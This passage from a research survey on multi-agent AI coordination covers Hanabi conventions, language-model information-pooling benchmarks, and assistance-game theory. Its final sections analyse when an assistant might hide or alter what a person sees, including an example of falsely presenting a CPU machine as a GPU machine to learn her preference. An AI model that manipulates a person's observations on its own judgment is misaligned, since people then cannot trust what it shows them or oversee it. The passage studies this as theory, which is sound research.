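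Cui and colleagues later trained all the levels of a similar hierarchy at once and got competitive results without a list of relabellings. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extended other-play to equivalences that are not simple relabellings. Forkel and colleagues used a simpler method in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025). They gave ordinary learning agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices random during training, and proved that a large enough bonus always leads to the same joint policy. In Hanabi, this method produced the best scores yet between independently trained agents, though in some other games it can't find the best policy of this kind.

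### Playing with human-like partners

Agents that can play with each other may still fail with people, whose conventions developed separately. To test this cheaply, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial partners from nearly 150,000 hanab.live games. The partners first learned to imitate the players, who followed the H-Group conventions taught on the site. They then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style. In this challenge, a third mistake reduces the score to 0.

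| Agent | Average score, two players | Average score, three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Agent trained to partner an imitator of human play | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| The human-like partners with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In two-player games, off-belief learning did best, although it had seen no human games. Other-play had a median of 19 but an average of only 13.91, because some of its games went very badly. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, scored 0 in at least half of its two-player games. Giving it a description of the conventions nearly doubled its two-player average but made little difference with three players, where it already beat the other entrants. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games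 in each setting, while the other agents played 1,000.

People also find it hard to play with unfamiliar partners. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two AI agents outscored human experts when each played with a range of strangers. The experts, who had all played for more than 500 hours, were clearly ahead only when their partners were also experts, although the groups were small.

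### Seventeen language models

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models from 2024 and 2025, mostly in teams made up of copies of one model. Each model played ten games at each team size from two to five. There were three kinds of prompt:

- "Watson" described the current state of the game and what each player had learned directly from hints.
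- "Sherlock" added the possible colours and ranks of every card, worked out by the game software, along with advice on strategy and an instruction to calculate probabilities.
- "Mycroft" removed these deductions and had the model keep its own notes from turn to turn.

Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13 even with Watson, while the others stayed below 10. Sherlock helped the reasoning models, adding 2.7 points on average for Grok-3-mini, but lowered the scores of all but one of the others. The best averages were between 15 and 18, about the level of the bottom quarter of human games in a collection of 80,699 and well below the 23 points that five simple programs get with the hat code. These scores count the points a team had at its third mistake, so they are higher than they would be under the rules of the human-like partners' challenge.

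Some mistakes were basic. Models repeated hints their partner already had, or played a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2, expecting three points for it. On the first turn, one small model, Qwen3-4B, could see that its partner held two playable 1s. It reasoned that any hint would be redundant because the partner already knew this, as if players could see their own cards.

Even the best models had trouble keeping track of what everyone knew. Compared with Sherlock, having to rely on their own notes lowered o3's score by about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini's by 2.1, and o4-mini's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 3.7. In one check, another copy of o4-mini scored the notes against the true state of the game, giving Grok-3-mini 0.46 and o4-mini 0.25, apparently out of 1.

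When one Grok-3-mini joined a team of o4-minis, the team's score was between those of the two models' own teams. Mixed teams of self-play agents often collapse, but this one did not. Perhaps the two models had few private codes that could conflict, but Ramesh and colleagues tried only this pairing.

Qwen3-4B improved by about 21% after training to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini, and it began to hint at 1s early and play them. In a separate run, reinforcement learning on ratings of individual moves raised its Sherlock average from 4.8 to 12.3, about 3 points short of o4-mini. When it kept its own notes, its average rose from 1.7 to 8.3. The researchers tested it on shuffles it had not trained on. It also won 73% of games, up from 61%, in a different cooperative game in which ten agents each choose a number and the total has to match a hidden target.

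### Conventions that clash

Newer models still assume conventions that their partners don't share. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several of them the cat-and-dog game and told them to play well with unfamiliar partners. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that it had no inherent reason to prefer either code, then switched the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that a lit light naturally meant a dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points that Alice can guarantee by removing the wall.

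Stronger models were not reliably better at this. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, and it nearly always turned on the light instead, which gave Bob no information.

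Players can use the names of things as a shared code, but it isn't dependable. In another game, models that wrote their strategies as programs coordinated almost perfectly by matching A to 1 and C to 2. Many of them also tried alphabetical order in the cat-and-dog game. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off" (although "off" comes first alphabetically), so they matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and matched it with "cat". A German description would reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

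In a small version of Hanabi, most failures again came from mismatched assumptions. Often the player who received a hint assumed the "Good Touch Principle" (players hint only at cards that the team will eventually play), but the player who gave the hint did not.

Hayler and colleagues gave both partners the same short set of written principles. One version told them to avoid any signal they could replace with an equivalent one, which is much the same test that other-play applies during training. The models then consistently removed the wall. Across nine small games, the principles reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

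The principles also made the models too cautious in games where partners could have developed a convention as they played. Off-belief learning would have the same fault, because its first level treats everything the partner has done as random. Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution the lesser problem because, in the cat-and-dog game, it limits the pair to 5 points instead of 10, while using conflicting codes loses them 10.

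## How well do language-model agents pool information in open conversation?

Hanabi limits what players can tell each other. Language-model agents can usually write whatever they like, in any format, over many turns, but they can still fail to pool what they know. An agent may never mention a fact its partner needs (a failure of disclosure), or may mention it in terms the partner misinterprets (a failure of shared meaning). The agents may also have all the facts and understand them but still choose badly (a failure of reasoning).

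To tell which of these happened when a score is low, researchers have to compare that score with another, such as the score of one agent that has all the facts.

### Half a maze each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models from 2024 and 2025 on 6 × 6 mazes, the same task Shi and colleagues later used to test probability messages. Two agents each have a map that shows only about half the cells. They talk for up to 50 turns and can move only when both agree. They get no instructions on how to name cells or who should lead. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 reads the transcript and extracts the route they took.

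The main score measures progress as (a − b)/a, where a is the number of steps in the shortest route and b is the number of steps from the pair's last valid position to the goal. A pair that gets stuck two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. The score is negative if the pair ends up further from the goal than it started.

Davidson and colleagues also gave each model the maze to solve alone, once with the full map and once with the two half-maps. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse with the two halves, so merging the maps was hard for them even without a partner. Virtually all the models did even worse when each half went to a separate copy of the model, a drop called the "collaboration gap". The table gives results for some pairs of identical models.

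| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Average progress | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1-mini can solve these mazes alone, but two copies working together almost never reached the goal. GPT-5, from August 2025, did almost as well in pairs as alone, and its few failures came from a notation that the scoring program didn't recognise. Its performance dropped only slightly on 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 mazes, while the other strong models that Davidson and colleagues tried got much worse.

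The gap probably overstates how much communicating hurts performance, because a model working alone writes out a whole route and can review it, while a pair has to agree on every step. A fairer comparison would make the lone model move one step at a time as well. Scoring also hurt some pairs. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the program counted as a failure. They also sometimes kept asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on. Long conversations probably don't explain the gap, since most ended within 20 to 40 short messages and few failures came from running out of turns.

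### Rows and columns

One conversation between two copies of Grok-3 went wrong over how to write a coordinate. In their maze, the cell to the right of the start was open and the cell below it was a wall. The first agent wrote the row before the column, so it called the right-hand cell (1,2) and correctly reported it open. It also listed the cell below, (2,1), as open, although its map hid that cell.

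The second agent could see the wall below the start, but it wrote the column first in its coordinates, so it called that cell (1,2). It objected that (1,2) was a wall and suggested moving down to (2,1), which its partner had described as clear. The first agent apologised and agreed, so they rejected the open cell and chose the one with the wall.

The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order, so comparing those positions couldn't expose the mix-up. The disagreement about (1,2) could have exposed it, because two correct maps of the same maze can't differ on whether a cell is open. The first agent noticed the conflict but trusted its partner's wall over its own clear path. The first agent had also misread its own map, and the pair might have avoided the wall if it had read the map correctly.

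Other pairs handled conflicts better. When Gemini 2.5 Flash insisted that a cell was a wall, Grok-3-mini pointed out that Gemini's own map showed a path there. Gemini checked and admitted that it had misread the map. Grok-3-mini could catch the error only because Gemini had already shared its map. In another game, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and wrongly corrected GPT-4.1, which went along with it.

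### Who speaks first

o3 typically opened a conversation by saying that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, listing every cell on its map and asking about the ones it couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini opened by saying that it could move right or perhaps down, and asked what its partner saw nearby. Davidson and colleagues found that such openings could affect the whole game. The table shows average progress for mixed pairs.

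| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger opens | Weaker opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.85 |

One reason is that the second speaker tends to copy the first. After a vague opening from GPT-4.1-mini, o3 still suggested coordinates, but it no longer described its whole map, and it planned only a step or two ahead. When o3 went first, GPT-4.1-mini adopted its notation. The last two rows show that having the stronger model go first doesn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to write short messages, which may be why it gained nothing from going first, though the difference in that row is within the margin of error.

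This suggested a cheap remedy, which Davidson and colleagues call *relay inference*, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one then takes over. They tested it with o3 as the strong model and either GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the weak one. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both. When two weak models started the conversation, bringing in o3 helped less the longer they had already been talking.

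When o3 sent its opening message, it had seen only half the maze, so it can't have given away a solution. But the message both fixed the notation and disclosed half the map, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. If o3's opening explained the notation without listing any cells, the effect of shared meaning would be easier to isolate. Another useful experiment would test whether the strong model is needed at all, since a fixed instruction to number the rows from the top and list every cell might do as well.

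Davidson and colleagues' statistical analysis of 53 pairings has the same limitation. They scored each pair on whether its members agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps, merged them, and did so early. This score correlated with progress at 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for the rest, but planning ahead did not help pairs that had taken none of the scored steps. The score combines disclosure with shared meaning, and language models did the labelling.

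### Menus and shared budgets

The benchmark from July 2026 by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, has three kinds of task, with 60 examples of each:

- In the numeric menu task, two agents choose dishes for two guests. Each agent sees part of the larder and one guest's score for every dish.
- In the semantic menu task, they see written descriptions of the guests instead, covering such things as allergies and favourite cuisines. The descriptions overlap and leave things out.
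- In task allocation, three agents divide ten tasks among themselves. Each knows its own resources and part of a shared budget, and only a leader can make the final decision.

The agents have up to six rounds to talk. Their score is their reward as a percentage of the best possible reward, or 0 if their plan needs more resources than they have. For comparison, a single agent gets all the group's information and decides in one round. The table gives the score for conversation first and the single agent second, both without outside tools.

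| Model | Numeric menu | Semantic menu | Task allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 / 97 | 56 / 91 | 80 / 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 / 97 | 78 / 92 | 53 / 80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 92 / 96 | 65 / 76 | 60 / 59 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 / 95 | 28 / 85 | 50 / 41 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35 / 90 | 38 / 78 | 53 / 77 |

Wang and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning and had them write out their thinking instead, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

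GPT-4.1-mini failed to pool information on the numeric menu. It chose nearly the best menu when it had all the facts, but almost never chose a workable one when it had to get half of them from a copy of itself. GPT-5.1's score barely fell on the numeric menu, but dropped from 91 to 56 on the semantic menu.

The GPT-5.1 agents apparently understood the guests well but lost track of the ingredients. Only 60% of their menus were valid, but those earned about 93% of the best possible reward on average, as good as the single agent's. A menu is invalid when there aren't enough ingredients to make it, and the agents received the ingredient lists in the same form in both menu tasks. Perhaps the descriptions of the guests left too little room for the ingredients, since each message had a length limit, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

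### When conversation beats one informed agent

In task allocation, two models in the table scored higher in conversation than alone with all the facts. GLM-4.7's gain of under two points is well within sampling error, and GPT-4.1-mini's gain of nine points could also be due to chance. The difference was clearer when agents could use a solver, a program that calculates the best plan from an agent's resource estimates. With the solver, GPT-4.1-mini scored 68 in conversation and 45 alone, and the smaller Qwen3-30B scored 60 and 36.

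Wang and colleagues attribute this to error-checking. In one failed case, the single agent calculated that a worker's three tasks would take 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 hours when the worker had only 6, but assigned all three anyway. In the conversation about the same problem, that worker rejected a proposal that exceeded its limits.

To separate the benefit of checking from the cost of splitting the facts, they added a condition in which the agents talked and each of them had all the facts. These are the task-allocation scores without the solver:

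| Model | One agent with all the facts | Conversation, facts split | Conversation, everyone has all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 49.7 | 55.0 |

GPT-5.1's score fell by about 15 points when the facts were split between agents, and discussion raised it by only 4. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell by 5 points with the split but rose by 14 with discussion, so it did better in conversation despite having to pool the facts. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts, since a single agent with several rounds to check its own plan might catch the same errors.

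### Ignoring a good answer

The solver also helps show whether a team failed at gathering information or at using it. It plans from an agent's own estimate of what the team has, so a good plan means the agent gathered the facts fairly accurately. In task allocation, the solver's last plan for GPT-5.1 would have earned 96.7 points on average, but GPT-5.1's teams never adopted that plan exactly and earned 76.1. They had most of the information they needed and lost about 20 points in deciding how to use it. On the numeric menu, the solver's plan for Qwen3-Next-80B would have earned only 42.3, so that model's estimates were themselves wrong.

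One example shows why a team might reject a good plan. Three agents running a cafeteria shared a stock of 341 units of ingredients, but each saw only a separate part of it (63, 74 and 204 units). One worker mistook its own part for the whole stock and concluded that the solver's plan was impossible, and the other worker distrusted the plan too. The leader, who could see 204 units, went along with them and moved to a "safer plan", and the team ended up without a valid allocation. All three had disclosed their numbers, but they hadn't agreed on what the numbers referred to.

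The leader's authority didn't help here, because the leader deferred to the workers. The scores can't isolate the effect of such authority, because only the task-allocation problems have a leader, and they also have more agents and more complicated limits than the menu tasks. Running the same problems with and without a leader would isolate that effect.

The mazes use the opposite rule, under which either agent can block a move. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 at best, compared with 0.88 for two copies of o3, so the veto did not fully protect the pair from the weaker agent's mistakes. A veto helps only an agent that can tell which moves are bad, and o3 needed its partner's half of the map to do that.

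### Three directors and a builder

With more than two agents, messages can also interfere with each other. In *CRAFT*, Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) study this with a team that has to build a block structure on a 3 × 3 grid. Three "directors" each see one side of the target. A "builder" sees only the current board and what the directors tell it. On each of 20 turns, one to three directors speak, and the builder then places a block, removes one or asks for clarification.

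Their theory starts from a speaker who anticipates the listener. Let z be what the speaker wants to convey, c the context and u a possible message. The speaker chooses u with a probability proportional to

S(u | z, c) × L(z | u, c).

S is how likely the speaker would be to use those words without considering the listener. L is how likely the speaker thinks the listener is to work out z from them. Suppose Ana wants Ben to put a blue block in the left corner. "Blue next" comes to mind with probability 0.7, but she expects him to guess the corner 30% of the time. "Blue in the left corner" comes to mind with probability 0.3, and she expects him to guess correctly 90% of the time. Multiplying S by L gives 0.21 and 0.27, so she uses the clearer message 0.27/(0.21 + 0.27) = 56% of the time instead of 30%.

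For three directors, the model multiplies their separate S terms by one joint term, L(z | u₁, u₂, u₃, c), which measures how well the builder can work out the goal from all three messages together. Messages that are good individually can do badly on the joint term. For example, a large block covers two cells, so a director who sees its long side may call it large while another, who sees only the end, calls it small. Both describe their view correctly, but the builder doesn't know which block to pick up. Messages can also do badly together when each director clearly describes a different useful move and the builder can make only one.

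However, Nath and colleagues' formula for the joint term doesn't capture this problem. It gives each message its own reward and adds the rewards up, so the model splits into three separate speakers, as their proof shows. To represent a clash, the reward would have to depend on the combination of messages.

### Correction spirals

The experiments tested 15 models from 2024 to 2026 as directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as the builder. To limit the effect of the builder's own planning on the results, the researchers gave it a list of up to five moves that would bring the board closer to the target. The builder was supposed to choose the move the directors were describing, but it sometimes made one that wasn't on the list. In the table, "excess removals" is the share of turns with a removal minus the share in which the list called for one.

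| Directors | Progress (0 to 1) | Turns with a removal | Excess removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 20% | 2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 12% | −12 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 28% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.29 | 40% | 27 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.26 | 54% | 47 points |

On average, the eight small and medium-sized open models made more progress (0.53) than the seven commercial ones (0.39). The difference coincided with what Nath and colleagues call *correction spirals*, in which directors asked for removals early in the game, before the board had accumulated any mistakes. Different directors could ask for different blocks to be removed, so the builder moved from one correction to the next without getting closer to the target. Removing a correct block uses two turns, one to take it away and another to put it back.

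Directors that made more use of what only they could see tended to make less progress, and excess removals statistically accounted for most of that link. Nath and colleagues conclude that better individual communicators can be worse at coordinating because they identify more things to correct. But this conclusion rests on a correlation across 15 models. The weak builder may also have contributed to the pattern, if it handled the stronger models' messages less well.

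CRAFT's rules also give the directors little chance to resolve disagreements before the builder acts. Each director can send at most one message per move. In a version of the puzzle with human players, one group took 23 turns of conversation, over about 30 seconds, to settle a single action.

To find out where communication broke down, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini grade three things:

- whether each director's private reasoning identified a missing block correctly;
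- whether its message added something new and took account of the others;
- whether the messages together were enough for a sensible builder to find a good move.

The first two grades were almost the same whether or not the builder then made a good move, but the third was much lower when it didn't. This fits the idea that the problem lies in the combination of messages. The evidence is weaker than it appears, though, because GPT-4o-mini was both builder and grader. It would probably grade a set of messages as insufficient if it had trouble interpreting them as the builder.

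### Telling the failures apart

Each kind of failure calls for a different comparison:

| Failure | Comparison that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The facts in the messages against the facts the decision requires |
| Shared meaning | What the sender meant against what the receiver now believes |
| Reasoning | The choice of one agent with all the facts against the best possible choice |

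Chu and Shen combine the first and third. They record which facts reach the agent that makes the final decision, and also give the same model all the private facts. If the model still fails, missing information can't be the reason. Their method also detects losses that no agent's mistake caused. In one task, one agent is told what a customer ordered, another is told what the product is like, and they have to judge whether the two match. A program that combined the agents' separate probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, even though both Qwen3.5 models had given exactly the right probabilities. One model given the agents' facts got all 60 right.

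Disclosure often fails because a decision needs many facts at once. In *PACE* (2026), which splits the evidence among debating agents, the agents disclosed all the private criteria in only 6% of cases. If the ten disclosures had been independent, the figure would have been 0.9%, which implies that agents shared a typical criterion about 62% of the time. So even when each agent usually shares what it knows, the team may almost never have all the facts. In the mazes, many of the smaller models never shared their maps and only asked about nearby cells as they went.

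Shared meaning is the hardest of the three to isolate. Wang and colleagues come closest, since their agents write down what they think the whole team has, and the researchers can check this against the truth. But an estimate may also be wrong because the partner never sent the number or because the agent added incorrectly. On the menu tasks, agents that overestimated more ingredients fell further behind the single agent, but this explained only 4% to 8% of the variation. A direct test would be to have agents send the same facts twice, once in notation they choose and once in notation fixed in advance, and compare the results.

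### Newer models

None of these three benchmarks includes models from late 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, August 2026), which tested four models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 18 customer-service tasks under different arrangements. In one, a single assistant had all the company's information and tools. In another, these were divided among six participants, and the agent had to find out who could do what. If it asked the wrong participant, that participant did not refer it to the right one.

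All four models did worse with six participants than with the single assistant, though the drop was statistically clear for only two. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with six, succeeding in 65% of trials. That was 11 points lower than with the single assistant, a difference within the margin of error. Across the range of models, the number of trials that ended with the agent still missing a fact it needed fell from 37 of 54 to 10, while mistakes in carrying out the task hardly changed. This suggests that newer models are better at obtaining information from others. But GPT-5.5 played the other participants, and Hsu and Lu can't tell whether a missing fact was due to a poor question or a poor answer.

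## Can withholding information help a partner with the same goal?

An agent can sometimes help a partner with the same goal most by hiding something from it. Many of the failures so far, however, happened because a fact never reached the agent who needed it, which suggests that partners should tell each other everything, at least when messages are free. There is also a theorem that free information never hurts an agent working alone, but it needs more care in a team, where hiding information can help.

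### The theorem for one decision-maker

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers an agent's expected payoff. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out the proof and finds earlier versions of the idea in work by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

Let f(j, k) be the part of action j's expected payoff that comes from cases where the evidence is k. An agent that doesn't look at the evidence has to take the same action in all cases, so it can earn at most maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that looks can pick the best action for each k and earn Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). This is never less, because the agent could always pick the action it would have chosen without looking.

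In the road game, going north earns 7 from open days and 0 from blocked days, while going south earns 4.2 from open days and 1.8 from blocked days. If Ben looks first, he can go north on open days and south on blocked days, which earns him 8.8 instead of 7. Looking adds nothing only when the same action is best whatever the evidence shows.

The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, then takes the best action, and that looking changes nothing else.

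### What survives in a team

Among rivals, information can hurt everyone. Suppose two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets 2. If they differ, the one who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the other colour, and each gets 3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get 2. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) attributes such losses to competition, since new information can shift the equilibrium to a worse one. If the two players shared their winnings, they would still name different colours after seeing the card, so the information would not hurt them.

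In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) argues that even among rivals, the loss from having more information comes from comparing equilibria of two different games. If a single larger game contains both situations, a player who alone learns more can't end up worse off.

*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which more information benefits every player. Emmons and colleagues note that this class includes games with a shared payoff, but the result covers only games in which all players act once, simultaneously. In a longer game, an agent's actions can also change what its partner sees.

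### An action that hides something

Emmons and colleagues study this in their assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward. They call one observation less informative than another if someone could produce the first from the second without knowing the state of the world, as when blurring a photograph. An action by the assistant is *observation-interfering* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative observation. Requiring equal effects excludes cases in which hiding something is a side effect of useful work.

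An assistant often does best by revealing even bad news. In one example, it installs software, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing and earn 0. If she can't tell whether it worked, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant first switches on error messages, she runs the experiment only when it will succeed, and the team earns 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant with no private information can always reach the best payoff without interfering with what the person observes.

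An assistant with private information may need to withhold information to help its partner. In one example, a person asks her computer to list which of ten versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, are available to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but not which are available. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it. The team earns 1 if she installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

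Suppose versions 2, 5 and 8 are available, and versions 5 and 9 are compatible. If the assistant leaves the list alone, she has a one in three chance of picking version 5, the only one that works. If it removes the incompatible versions, she sees only version 5, installs it and earns 1. In the full example, every combination with at least one working version is equally likely. She then picks a working version about 53% of the time from the complete list and every time from the filtered list.

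Each removal is an interfering action, and every optimal solution to this game includes some interfering actions. Unlike the hat code in Hanabi, the method needs no agreement in advance, because she can choose correctly by taking the list at face value.

### Judging the whole policy

The definition above covers a single action in isolation. If the person knows only that version 2 is missing from the list, she has just lost a fact. But if she knows that the assistant's rule is to remove exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the list which versions are both available and compatible. She no longer learns whether the incompatible versions are available, but she doesn't need to know that.

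Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world and the reward would give the person a more informative observation, counting what she can infer from the policy itself. The filtering rule does not interfere under this definition, and they proved that every assistance game has an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy does not interfere.

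The proof uses the same idea as Good's, that an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Suppose the assistant in an optimal pair of policies could switch to a more informative policy. The person could then blur each observation into what she would have seen before and act as she used to, so the payoff would stay the same. Because there are infinitely many policies, such switches might never end. Emmons and colleagues avoid this by choosing the optimal policy that leaves the person least uncertain about the world, since no policy can be more informative than that one.

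Even the policy that lets an assistant tell a person the most may include actions that, considered individually, interfere with what the person observes. Suppose a gauge shows a random negative number on cold days and a random positive one on warm days, and the assistant can replace the reading with its own estimate of the temperature. Each replacement destroys the original reading, but the person learns more about the temperature.

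This depends on what the person knows about the policy. If she knows it, or has calibrated beliefs about which policies are likely, she can form calibrated beliefs about the world even from a censored list. Emmons and colleagues therefore use the term "interference" instead of "deception". If she wrongly thinks the list is complete, she will still install a working version, but she may conclude that version 2 is no longer available.

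### Learning what the person wants

An assistant may also hide something to learn from a person's choice. Suppose the person picks one of two computers for a job today, and the assistant will pick one for her next job. She cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly whether a CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. Her pick earns 1 if she gets the kind she likes, and the assistant's later pick earns 10 if it matches her preference between GPU and CPU.

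Today both computers are CPU machines. If she sees this, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about the choice worth 10. If the assistant makes one of them look like a GPU machine, it learns from her pick whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs, but she gets her favourite brand only half the time. With even odds on each preference, the true display earns 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and the false one earns 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

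She could also reach 10.5 with a true display by picking the first computer to signal that she prefers GPUs and the second to signal that she prefers CPUs. But she and the assistant would have to agree on this code in advance, and she would have to ignore which computer she wants today. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible. If she instead takes the computer she likes, the assistant's best policy interferes under both definitions.

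The assistant could instead just ask her. Emmons and colleagues reply that questions become a burden when the assistant has many decisions to make. But the assistant could limit that burden by asking rarely, since one question about GPUs and CPUs could settle many later choices.

### Sparing a person a harder choice

The third incentive comes from human error. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model, *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value). When β is close to 0, she picks almost at random, and when β is large, she nearly always picks the best option. For any given β, she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

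In their example, she has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual says which is better and by how much. A short summary says only which is better, so to her the better setting is worth 4 on average. With β = 1, these are the results:

| What she reads | Picks the better setting when it is worth 1 | When it is worth 7 | Average payoff |
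|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 73% | 99.9% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98% | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary helps because it stops her from becoming careless when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that a long manual is easier to misread. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't account for length.

The summary is worse than the manual for people who often make mistakes. In this example, it helps only if β is above about 0.78. At β = 0.25, the payoff is 3.26 with the manual and 2.92 with the summary. Emmons and colleagues show that a sufficiently error-prone person always does at least as well with the extra information. Someone who rarely errs does better without it if it reveals only how much better the best option is, not which option is best.

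### When the reasons for hiding go away

| Reason for hiding something | Does a free channel remove it? | Does an optimal partner remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows a fact the person needs | Yes, if the assistant can message the person | No, for single actions; yes, for whole policies |
| The assistant needs to learn a preference | Yes, if the person can message the assistant | Yes |
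| The person makes mistakes | No | Yes |

A communication channel doesn't solve the last problem, because the person can already get all the facts but has trouble using them. In the other two cases, it matters which way messages can travel. The assistant that disguised a computer would still have a reason to do so if it could send messages but not receive them.

Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, even when assistants can send text, because messages take time and effort and the assistant and the human may not understand each other.

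### How much to hide

To measure the trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant can hide products but can't speak, and the person chooses among the rest using only the numbers she sees. The assistant's best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting each second number it can't see as 0.5.

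If the person always picks the highest number she can see, it is possible to calculate the average payoffs exactly:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second numbers | Sees two | Sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Hiding a product tells the person choosing something about the second numbers but keeps her from using one of the first numbers. An assistant with no private information should hide nothing, one that sees two of the second numbers should hide one product, and one that sees all five should hide two or three. If it hides four, only one product is left and nothing she knows can affect the choice.

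The simulations, with 30,000 games for each setting, followed the same pattern. They also varied the person's error rate for an assistant that sees two numbers. When the person chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the assistant did best by hiding four products. In the manual example, by contrast, the most error-prone people needed more information. The results differ because the assistant can now remove bad options as well as facts about them.

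### Keeping a third party's secret

Sometimes an agent withholds a fact because it has a duty to someone else to keep that fact secret. Suppose Ana knows that the north road is blocked by a police operation that she has promised not to mention. Ben only needs to know that the road is blocked, so she can keep her promise and the team still averages 8.8. Her promise is harder to keep if he asks how long the road will stay closed, because a useful answer may reveal the reason.

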